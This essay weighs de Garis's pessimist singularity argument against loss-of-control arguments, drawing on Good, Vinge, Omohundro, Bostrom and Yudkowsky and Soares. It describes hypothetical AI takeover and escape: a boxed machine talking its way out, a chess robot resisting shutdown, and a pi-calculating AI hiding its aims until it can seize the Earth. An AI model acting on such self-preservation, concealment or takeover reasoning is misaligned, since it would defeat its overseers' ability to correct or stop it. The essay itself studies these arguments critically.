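# Extinction by superintelligent AI: the pessimist case for the singularity compared with loss-of-control arguments

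## The two arguments and their terms

The pessimist case for the singularity is the argument that machines able to improve themselves would become vastly more intelligent than people and escape human control, and might exterminate humanity. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who called such godlike machines artilects, made an early and stark version of the argument in 1989, and later writers argued for it from different premises. A separate literature argues that people could lose control of AI systems without any runaway growth in machine intelligence, and could lose it permanently while everyone stays alive. Both arguments depend on whether people can keep AI systems under control, so evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

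### Good, Vinge and the runaway

The mechanism in the first argument goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. He defined this as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

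An article in Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote Good's passage almost always leave out the proviso, along with the opening sentence about survival. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, reproduces the passage in *The Singularity* (2010) but stops just before the proviso. Yet the proviso contains the whole problem of control. Good expected to learn the method of control from the machine itself, which is awkward because people would need its cooperation before they had any means of securing it.

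Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described the same process more cheerfully. He proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, a problem later writers seldom mention. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

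This report uses separate terms for two parts of Good's picture. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until machine intelligence is far beyond human intelligence. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may continue at a steady pace or gradually stop.

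The term "ultraintelligent" has given way to *superintelligence*, meaning a machine or a system of machines that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the wording of a petition against building superintelligence, which CBS News quoted in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* in September 2026, when superintelligence was still hypothetical. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS that a massive cluster of AIs together smarter than all eight billion people would certainly count. Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

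The word *singularity* is less precise. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He meant the point at which beings smarter than humans drive progress, so that people's models of the world stop working. He thought this could happen in four ways: computers could "wake up", networks could do so together with their users, people and computers could become very closely linked, or biology could be used to improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

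*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, notes that other writers use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself. Chalmers does so too, and he also describes a strict mathematical sense. Suppose that machine researchers need two years to double computing speed. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes them one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, but it allows speeds far beyond the human. The most useful meaning for the extinction argument lies between the loose and the strict ones. It defines the singularity as the point after which, because of an intelligence explosion, human affairs can no longer continue as before and nobody can predict them.

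Vinge thought that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He did not believe that people could lock it up, either. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would pass in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and over several such years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them.

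Vinge wrote that the singularity could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, but added that it might not be the scariest. He pictured minds of roughly human level kept as components inside larger machines, some of them doing nothing but processing signals.

### The extinction argument in five premises

Neither Good nor Vinge set out his reasoning as a numbered argument. Put that way, the case for extinction has five premises:

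1. People will build machines of human-level ability.
2. Those machines will improve themselves until they far exceed human ability.
3. Their goals will not stay under human control.
4. Those goals will give them a reason to kill people, or leave them indifferent to whether people die.
5. They will be able to do it, and people will not be able to stop them.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply only that there will be a superintelligence. Chalmers's formal version of the singularity argument ends with the same conclusion. It has three steps, each qualified by "absent defeaters": to human-level AI, then to AI more intelligent than any human, then to superintelligence. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. Chalmers also grants that the argument assumes intelligence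 is a single quantity that can be compared across systems. A critic who denies that assumption can object to premise 2 whether or not superintelligence would be dangerous.

The first problem is with premise 3. A difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended is usually called *misalignment*. It is common in weak systems but mostly harmless, because people can correct or unplug them. Premise 3 holds only if the misalignment persists despite attempts to correct it.

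Premise 4 has two halves, and the second is easy to overlook. A machine need not hate people to wipe them out, just as people who drain a marsh to build houses need not hate the frogs. Good wrote something similar in 1970, suggesting that if machines took over, people might become "redundant and ultimately extinct", without a massacre. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), reprinted the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Vinge gives little support for this premise in his essay. He relies mainly on analogies with how people treat animals, and these support different conclusions, since people have wiped out some species, farm others and pamper their pets.

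The same timeline bears on premise 5 because it includes Good's reply to anyone who would simply cut the power. The machine could recommend its own operators and ensure they were well paid. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The machine needs no force until late in the story, when Good has it imprison or execute its remaining opponents. The scenario depends on people continuing to take the machine's advice, which is an assumption about human institutions as much as about machines.

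The probability that all five premises hold falls quickly with each added premise, because it is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, someone who gives each premise 90 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with 59 percent for extinction. At 80 percent per premise the result is 33 percent, and at 50 percent it is about 3 percent. A machine that has improved itself very far (premise 2) is also much harder to stop (premise 5), so multiplying by a low probability for premise 5 taken alone would give too low a result. The product also covers only this route to extinction, so a low result does not show that AI is safe.

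### Optimists and pessimists

A singularity pessimist agrees with the singularity optimist that premises 1 and 2 are true, unlike an AI pessimist in the ordinary sense, who may doubt that the technology will amount to much. An optimist may reject premise 3 and expect the machines to stay under control, or reject premise 4 and expect them to be kind even if they slip out of control. An NPR commentary carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH places Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), among the optimists, who expect artificial intelligence to help rid the world of disease and extend human lives beyond their biological limits.

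The same person can hold both outlooks. In a 1959 passage that lukeprog also reprints, Good thought that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Chalmers, too, lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results.

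A third group rejects the premises that the other two share. The NPR commentator, for example, called the singularity science fiction and remarked that nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. Few people would put it that way in 2026, but some still doubt that superintelligence is near. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Such doubts weaken the optimist's hopes and the pessimist's fears equally, but they have much less force against the loss-of-control argument.

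### Four outcomes that are not the same

The standard definition of *loss of control* comes from a periodic research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said "no clear path to regaining control" instead. The newer wording includes cases in which people can see how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly.

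*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition than the Bengio report, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A chatbot that surprises its makers could meet that definition, but it would fall far short of the Bengio report's, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. Much of the disagreement over whether loss of control "has already happened" comes from people using different definitions. The stricter definition is the one that matters for humanity's future.

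Writers also differ on how people lose control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, competition and growing trust in AI lead people to hand over important decisions, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to review. This requires no hostile AI and very little misalignment in any individual system. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, while *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both.

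Three worse outcomes are often called by the same name. *Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Extinction* is the death of every human being.

Suppose an AI system copies itself through the world's data centres, and for months nobody finds a way to remove it. Governments eventually wipe and rebuild much of the network, at enormous cost. This is loss of control but not disempowerment, because people still run their own affairs afterwards.

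Now suppose that machines take over government permanently. They rule well, and people are healthy and free in their private lives while science and the arts flourish, but no vote or revolt could remove them. Humanity is disempowered, though arguably without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes the future worth having would call this a drastic loss too. The boundary between disempowerment and existential catastrophe therefore depends on what one values, so experiments cannot settle it.

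An existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog summarises, machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They do this by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. If that lasts for ever, humanity loses nearly everything it might have become. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states in a footnote that even a permanent loss of control need not cause extinction, and may instead result in a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity.

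Extinction can happen without loss of control, so the four outcomes are not strictly successive steps. For example, a person could order an obedient machine to design a plague. Such misuse is a serious danger, but it does not affect premise 3.

The loss-of-control argument does not need premise 2, because systems well short of superintelligence might be enough if people deploy them widely and give them access to important things. It does not need premise 4 either, because people can lose control without anyone dying. Active loss of control still requires premise 3, while the passive kind requires over-reliance instead. Both need only a much weaker version of premise 5, that people cannot take back control without losses they could not bear. Fewer and weaker assumptions make the conclusion easier to reach, but the conclusion is also weaker, and getting from loss of control to everyone's death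 requires premise 4 and the full premise 5.

Growth models and measurements of AI doing AI research bear on premises 1 and 2. Expert surveys bear on the chain as a whole. Laboratory experiments and real incidents bear mainly on premise 3, and on premise 5 where they show what AI systems can do against resistance. The evidence on premise 4 is mostly philosophical argument about goals, and the evidence on the lethal part of premise 5 is scenario studies of how everyone could die.

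## De Garis's case that godlike machines could exterminate humanity

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, spent much of his career building early versions of the machines he warned about. During the 1990s he worked in Japan on what he called artificial brains, large collections of simulated neural networks. He generated many networks at random, kept the ones that did a task best, copied them with small random changes, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times, rather than designing them by hand. He expected people to build far greater machines in much the same way, without understanding in detail what they had made.

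De Garis published the argument several times over two decades. *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), an article in AI Magazine, predicted that within a generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He called for a world conference on who or what should then be the dominant species. His reasoning is clearest in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a philosophy paper written the same year as the article. He had a draft of a book, *The Artilect War*, by 2001 and published it in 2005. In 2008 he condensed it into a conference paper with the same title.

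De Garis considered it possible that artilects would exterminate humanity. He considered it almost certain that people would go to war with each other over whether to build artilects, and that billions would die.

### The reasoning of 1990

De Garis began his argument with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom would lead. He thought AI researchers were repeating the mistake with something worse than an atomic bomb, which people control because it is "totally stupid".

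Genes fix the architecture of a human brain, but an artilect could change its own. It could run what de Garis called "Darwinian experiments" on parts of itself and keep the changes that worked. It could add components with no obvious limit, and its signals would travel about a million times faster than those of nerve cells. It might also discover general principles of intelligence and rebuild itself to fit them. Each redesign would speed up the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The machine might then pass a "take-off point", after which people would seem to artilects as mice seem to people.

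In de Garis's account, an artilect improves itself by trial and error, but he did not ask whether improvements become harder to find, which is the central question in modern growth models. He had reason to ask, because most mutations in his own experiments with evolved networks made the network worse. An artilect would have to make up for that with speed, or work out its improvements in advance instead of guessing.

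Good had hoped that the ultraintelligent machine would be docile. De Garis called this hope naive. He accepted that people would build plainly intelligent machines that were entirely obedient, but he did not count these as artilects, which are "by definition" beyond human control. Premise 3 of the extinction argument, that the machines' goals will not stay under human control, is therefore true by definition and needs no evidence. But premise 1 becomes harder to establish, because somebody now has to build a machine that is free to rewrite itself. De Garis expected military rivalry to bring this about, since neither side could let the other have smarter "soldier robots". Rivalry explains why an army would want smarter robots, but the army would also want them to obey, so it would have reason to let them rewrite themselves only if that were the fastest way to make them smarter.

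One part of a machine can monitor and adjust another, and a third can monitor the first, but the chain has to end somewhere. At the top are structures that no higher part evaluates, which de Garis called "givens". An artilect that wanted to change one of its givens would need a standard for telling whether the change was an improvement. In biology the standard is survival, and de Garis thought it "just possible" that the artilect would have no other.

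De Garis overlooked the possibility that an artilect could judge a new top-level setting by its current one. For example, a machine whose top-level setting is to help people could reject any replacement that wouldn't help them. Survival becomes the standard only if the changes are blind, or if many different artilects compete and only some last. De Garis assumed that the changes would be random, so his conclusion follows from his assumptions, but a careful machine might not satisfy them.

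Survival as a standard also requires that things can die, but De Garis thought an artilect might be as immortal as a cancer cell. If its "parents" judged it a failed experiment, it might refuse to let them switch it off. But if they let every failure live, each experiment would add another immortal consumer of scarce materials. De Garis thought artilects could limit their experiments, and stagnate as a result, replace old versions with new ones, or emigrate into space.

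The danger to people comes from random change combined with scarcity. Some changes may reach the artilect's "moral circuits", so that it no longer feels sympathy for humans. Writing a moral code into the machine at the start would not prevent this. De Garis considered Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, useless for a machine that alters itself at random. People also could not inspect each change and veto the bad ones, because understanding the changes would take more intelligence than people have. If materials on Earth then ran short, artilects might decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species.

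In the same paper, however, he said it was more credible that artilects would leave Earth, because there are a trillion trillion other stars and a sufficiently advanced machine would hardly want to stay on one provincial planet. This weakens the motive he gave for extermination, since a shortage on Earth matters little to a machine that can mine elsewhere. The danger remains, though, because some artilects might stay behind, and those that left might use up much of the Earth first. De Garis also considered shipping willing researchers to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but objected that the artilects might return and easily defeat any defences.

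### How many times smarter?

In the 2008 paper, De Garis quantified what he meant by "godlike". He began with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, for a total of about 10¹⁵ connections. If each connection signals at most ten times a second, the brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits a second.

To estimate the machine's speed, de Garis used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extended the trend until a single atom stores one bit, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld object would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the object performs roughly 10⁴⁰ bit operations a second, which is 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. (Multiplying these figures gives 10³⁹, but a factor of ten matters little here.) An artilect the size of an asteroid would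 reach 10⁵² operations a second, or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. In the book draft de Garis had put the asteroid at 10⁵⁵, a thousand times higher, which suggests how loose these estimates are.

De Garis's premise that commercial memory would store one bit per atom by 2020 was wrong, and commercial chips in 2026 still use a great many atoms for each bit. This weakens his argument less than one might expect. Even if a device needed a million atoms per bit and switched a million times more slowly than he assumed, it would still perform 10²⁸ operations a second, a trillion times his figure for the brain.

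Heat is a more serious obstacle. Ordinary computers erase information as they work, and erasing each bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, approximately, at room temperature. At 10⁴⁰ erasures a second, the hand-held artilect would give off more than a hundred times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even the slower device would give off about 30 megawatts. De Garis knew that such circuits would explode, so he proposed reversible computing, in which the inputs of every step can be worked out from its outputs and the machine erases nothing. This is sound physics in principle, but practical reversible circuits produce almost no heat only when they run slowly, and de Garis wanted them to switch every femtosecond.

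Size also limits how fast an artilect could think. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses a brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. De Garis's draft includes computers made from asteroids hundreds of kilometres across, and light needs a millisecond to cross 300 kilometres. Neighbouring parts of such an artilect might exchange signals a million times faster than neurons do, but the machine as a whole could not reach a decision much faster than a person.

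None of these numbers measures intelligence. De Garis himself wrote in the 2008 paper that the supercomputers of the day were close to the brain's bit rate and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". If two systems with similar bit rates can differ that much in intelligence, a ratio of bit rates cannot be a ratio of intelligence. Extra speed can also add little to what a machine can do. Suppose a machine solves a puzzle by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a machine 10²⁴ times faster can handle only about 80 more choices in the same time. De Garis hoped that quantum computing would break this limit by handling all the combinations at once. But a measurement returns only one of them, and quantum computers gain a large advantage only on problems with a suitable structure.

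Colleagues had already accused de Garis of confusing computing power with intelligence, and he replied in the book draft. He argued that nature has built intelligent beings out of molecules, so it can be done, and science can copy the method. Molecule-sized robots would show how the brain works. Researchers would then develop an "intelligence theory" that explained why Einstein's brain outperformed most others, and engineers would extend whatever made the difference. The first half of this answer is strong, but the second half assumes that a trend among human brains continues far beyond them, and de Garis gave no evidence that it does.

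De Garis's account of how the machines gain their power has changed since 1990. In the early paper, the artilect redesigns itself until its intelligence takes off. In the 2008 version, the power comes from denser hardware and from neuroscientists, whose discoveries make the robots on sale a little smarter each year. The book draft contains both accounts. The later version barely depends on an intelligence explosion. It does depend on a science of the brain, and that part of the forecast was wrong. The leading AI systems of 2026 run on artificial neural networks, as he expected, but their developers did not wait for a theory of how the brain works. Slower progress also fits his other catastrophe, a war over artilects, because people can form parties and raise armies only if they have decades to see the artilects coming.

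### The war over building them

De Garis expected humanity to divide over whether to build artilects. *Cosmists* want to build them and accept the risk to humanity, because they regard doing so as the next step in evolution and as a kind of religion compatible with science. *Terrans* are opposed, because the risk is zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect. *Cyborgs* want to become artilects by adding components to their brains, and some hope that this will make the quarrel pointless. De Garis thought that naive, since people would convert at different rates. He estimated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain, so a Terran would see a person with such a grain in their head as an artilect in disguise.

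The war starts because the Terrans decide that killing a few million Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people, and that they must act before artilects exist, because afterwards it will be too late. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves in advance. In a version from the 1990s, the Cosmists escape into space to build their machines and the Terrans go after them. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised that version from an interview in Wired and contrasted it with Hans Moravec's view that AIs in space would leave the Earth alone for a time.

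By 2008, de Garis's scenario had the Terrans start by seizing a world government, which he thought likely to exist by the middle of the century. This is odd, because a world government could ban artilects and inspect laboratories without exterminating anybody, and in 1990 he had argued for creating one partly to impose such a ban. He would probably have answered that the artificial-brain industry, which by then would be the largest in the world, would be too powerful to stop.

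De Garis called the result "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He got the number by extending a graph of war deaths to the late 21st century. The graph shows 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

De Garis's projection holds if deaths keep growing by the same factor. His figures rise 50- to 100-fold between 1815 and 1945, and another 130 years at that rate gives 2.5 to 10 billion dead by 2075, the upper end of which is roughly everybody. But extending a straight line from the first war to the last gives only 100 to 200 million, and three points are too few to show which curve is right. The result also depends on which points are chosen. Many historians put the dead of the Napoleonic Wars at several million, and starting from 5 million, the same method gives between half a billion and 2 billion. The graph also omits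 China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864 by the usual estimates. With that war included, the death toll barely rises between the 1860s and 1918.

De Garis was estimating how many people any major war late in the century would kill, so the absence since 1945 of a war nearly as deadly as the Second World War does not refute him. His graph is a rough measure of how many people weapons can kill, and nuclear arsenals make a war with a billion dead believable without it. The graph cannot show that the war will happen. He based that prediction on the quarrel between Cosmists and Terrans, for which his evidence was a show of hands.

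After his lectures, de Garis asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but the votes split about 50/50, sometimes 60/40 either way. At first he suspected that people were voting more or less at random because the ideas were new to them. He then spent more of his talks on the Terran case and the horrors of gigadeath, but the vote stayed close to even.

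This is weak evidence, because the people had chosen to attend a talk about artilects, and de Garis did not say how many voted or how large the risk was supposed to be. Someone who imagines a one percent chance of extinction is answering a different question from someone who imagines 50 percent. Even if the split is real, it is not evidence that war is likely, because people who half agree with the other side are not usually eager to fight it. De Garis noticed that most people were torn, as he was, and that only a minority belonged clearly to one camp, but he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

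De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist, and wrote that he would be horrified if history remembered him as the father of gigadeath. The profile *Hugo de Garis*, on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, calls him a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions" for building brains while warning that brain building may destroy the world. The contradiction does not make him wrong, and if anything it slightly supports his prediction that some people will knowingly take the risk, since he was one of them.

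### Unpredictable does not mean hostile

De Garis's argument that artilects could exterminate humanity doesn't establish a motive. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he wrote that artilects might decide "for whatever reason" that humans are an inferior pest and exterminate them. He had good grounds for saying that nobody could predict what an artilect would want, but that also means nobody can predict that it will want people dead.

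De Garis tried to fill this gap in his argument with comparisons. People swat a mosquito without considering that it is a marvel of molecular engineering that no scientist could build. They slaughter cattle, tread on ants and wash spiders down the plughole. Elsewhere he compared an artilect talking to a person with a person talking to a rock.

Like Vinge's analogies with animals, these comparisons imply different things about how artilects would treat people. People swat mosquitoes because mosquitoes bite, but de Garis usually described humans as far too feeble to hurt or even annoy an artilect. The best argument for the pest comparison, which he did not make, is that humans could build a second artilect to rival the first. People kill cattle for food, but an artilect has no such use for people. The rock comparison suggests indifference rather than hostility, since he thought that artilects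 might find human thought so slow that they would get bored and ignore it.

People do quarry them, though, which suggests a better argument than the one about pests. In the book draft, de Garis imagined an artilect in the form of a hollow sphere around a star, absorbing all of its light. In our solar system, he wrote, the asteroids could supply the building material. He offered this as an example of godlike power. But if the sphere were smaller than the Earth's orbit, the Earth would go dark and everyone on it would die, whether or not the artilect had ever thought about people. As with the marsh and its frogs, the inhabitants could die simply because something powerful needed a lot of resources and had no particular concern for them.

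The 1990 paper gives some reason to expect that artilects would lack concern for people. If each major redesign had a one percent chance of damaging the circuits responsible for this concern, and nothing repaired the damage, the chance that the concern was still intact would be about 37 percent after 100 redesigns and below one percent after 500. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the artilect does nothing to protect those circuits, although a machine that cared about people would have every reason to. Even so, an artilect that keeps experimenting on itself at random will probably stop caring about people eventually.

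De Garis's point about survival could explain the appetite. If many artilects vary, copy themselves and compete for materials, those that take the most will leave the most copies, and any that hold back for the sake of people will become a smaller share of the population. This is probably the best defence of de Garis, and it uses only what he wrote in 1990.

This argument depends on a population of competing artilects. A single machine with no rivals would not face that pressure. The better-argued motive in that case is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals all give an agent reasons to survive and gather resources. De Garis also gave little support for premise 5, that the machines would be able to kill everyone and people could not stop them. He wrote that extermination would be "as easy as pie" for an artilect. That may well be true of a being 10²⁴ times as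 intelligent as a person, but his arithmetic never showed that such a being was possible.

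## Philosophical arguments about what a superintelligence would want

De Garis's artilects might kill people because they regard them as pests, or because random changes have damaged whatever made them care. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), later made the case without either assumption. The machine they describe protects its goals carefully and has no opinion of people. It harms them because they are in its way or because it can use what they are made of. Both writers asked what follows from having a goal and being good at reaching it, so their support for premises 3 and 4 is only as good as their assumptions about goals.

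### The chess robot

Omohundro began with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later reduced the self-preservation argument to one line in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

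The inference is valid, but a machine has a reason to stay on only if its goal concerns the future of the world and it knows that someone could switch it off. The strongest chess programs play far better than any person but do nothing to stay switched on, because they only search for a good move in the current position.

The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, because the change would lead it to play less chess. De Garis overlooked careful machines like Omohundro's robot, which judges any change to its goal by the goal it already has.

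Such care to preserve its goals would help a kind machine stay kind, but it would also give a machine whose goal is slightly wrong a reason to stop its developers from correcting it. An ordinary mistake could make premise 3 true in this way. However, agents sometimes have reason to let their goals change. Bostrom pointed out that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, and that people who decide to have a child often expect to acquire new values as a result.

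*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro's talk about his paper, uses a result from economics to argue that we should expect an AI system to have one consistent goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and money without ending up anywhere they like better. An agent that avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to notice its inconsistencies and remove them wherever this took few enough resources.

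Bostrom was less sure. An agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if no one exploits them. The theorem also does not restrict what the agent values, so a machine that cared above all about shutting down when told to could be perfectly consistent. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that real AI systems will pursue the kind of goal that makes the chess robot dangerous.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

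Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. With it, he rejected the common assumption that a being wise enough to outthink everyone would also be wise enough to behave well. The name comes from the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is the final goal, there is a possible machine at nearly every point.

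Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful whatever the end is, just as knowledge of chemistry helps both a doctor and a poisoner, so an agent can become better at it without changing its ends. The philosopher David Hume similarly held that beliefs cannot move people to act without a desire. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, because even if moral beliefs can move an agent by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

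He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple machine could not store a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to become less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

Given Bostrom's definition of intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is hard to deny, but it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not show how easy any particular combination would be to build. He separately claimed that a superintelligence valuing only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one valuing human welfare. That was more plausible in 2012, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing the goal down. The leading systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody knows how to make one value only the decimals of pi. This weakens Bostrom's claim about pi, but it isn't very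 reassuring, because developers also cannot simply write in the goal they want.

### A machine that calculates pi

The second thesis is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate aims. Bostrom's examples include surviving, acquiring resources, keeping their present goals, thinking better and improving their technology. He illustrated what could follow with an AI whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

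Suppose a company gives a superintelligent system the goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. The machine will calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive. It will also calculate more if its future self has the same goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, so it has a reason to acquire the energy and raw materials for them. People are a threat to the machine because they could switch it off or build a rival. They are also a resource, because it could use the matter and energy in their bodies, farmland and power stations for computing.

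While people are stronger, the machine gets the most decimals by cooperating, so it would not attack at once and might do its job very well. Suppose it expects to calculate 10²⁰ decimals before the company loses interest, 10³⁰ if it seizes the Earth, and none if it tries and fails. With these illustrative numbers, attempting a takeover has the higher expected yield once the chance of success exceeds one in ten billion. A patient machine would still wait for better odds. The company would see nothing wrong until the attack, because the machine's goal would not have changed since it was installed.

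This example is persuasive mostly because of the words "as many as possible". Bostrom also discussed an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. He argued that it might keep acquiring resources to recount them, so long as recounting had no downside. But if an agent is already 99.9999 percent certain of having its paperclips, conquering the world can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. It would be foolish to start a war that had a greater chance than that of destroying them. A limited goal therefore makes a machine much safer while people can still fight back, but offers little protection if the machine could win without risk.

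Bostrom's conclusion follows if a machine has an unlimited goal, values nothing else, and can defeat people with little effort. Whether anyone will build such a machine is an empirical question. His argument also applies most clearly to a machine without rivals. He granted that other superintelligences would complicate a machine's reasons for acting, in ways that nobody fully understands. Even a machine with a use for the Earth's resources might leave some people alive.

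### Why training might produce the wrong goal

Bostrom showed that a harmless-looking goal could be deadly, but not that developers would fail to instil a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers would fail. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a summary of the argument on the book's website, they say that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any person and will probably succeed at some point. They add that current methods give people very little ability to choose what future such an AI steers towards, and that most of the many possible futures are bad.

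Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals. They start with a network of billions of numbers and repeatedly adjust them so that the outputs score better. This process keeps whatever inner workings earn a high score, and several different goals may earn the same score during training. The differences between those goals matter only when the system meets a situation that training did not include.

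Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favored traits that left human ancestors with more surviving descendants, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which led to more descendants at the time. Once they had the technology, people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy these desires without helping anyone reproduce. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly come to value something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, such as signs of approval. If it became powerful enough, it might find ways to get more of it without helping anyone.

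The analogy with natural selection shows that a process can select for one thing and produce agents that want another. It is less useful for estimating how often this happens. Natural selection is unguided, whereas developers can test a system, find faults and train it again. Selection also partly succeeded, since most parents care deeply about their children. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers run their tests while the machine is too weak to take over, but its goal has to be right once it is strong enough. Parental love is also a poor model for partial success if the machine ends up caring about something only loosely related to people.

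They defend the last step, that most directions are bad, by analogy. Someone could write many stories about how the world came to have exactly eight whales, all purple, in two hundred years, but the stories would not make that outcome likely, because it is too specific to happen unless powerful forces push towards it. They say the same of a superintelligence whose wishes happen to suit humans. But developers are trying to build such a superintelligence, while nobody is trying to breed eight purple whales. The comparison holds only if the developers' efforts have little effect, so it cannot be an independent reason to believe that training fails.

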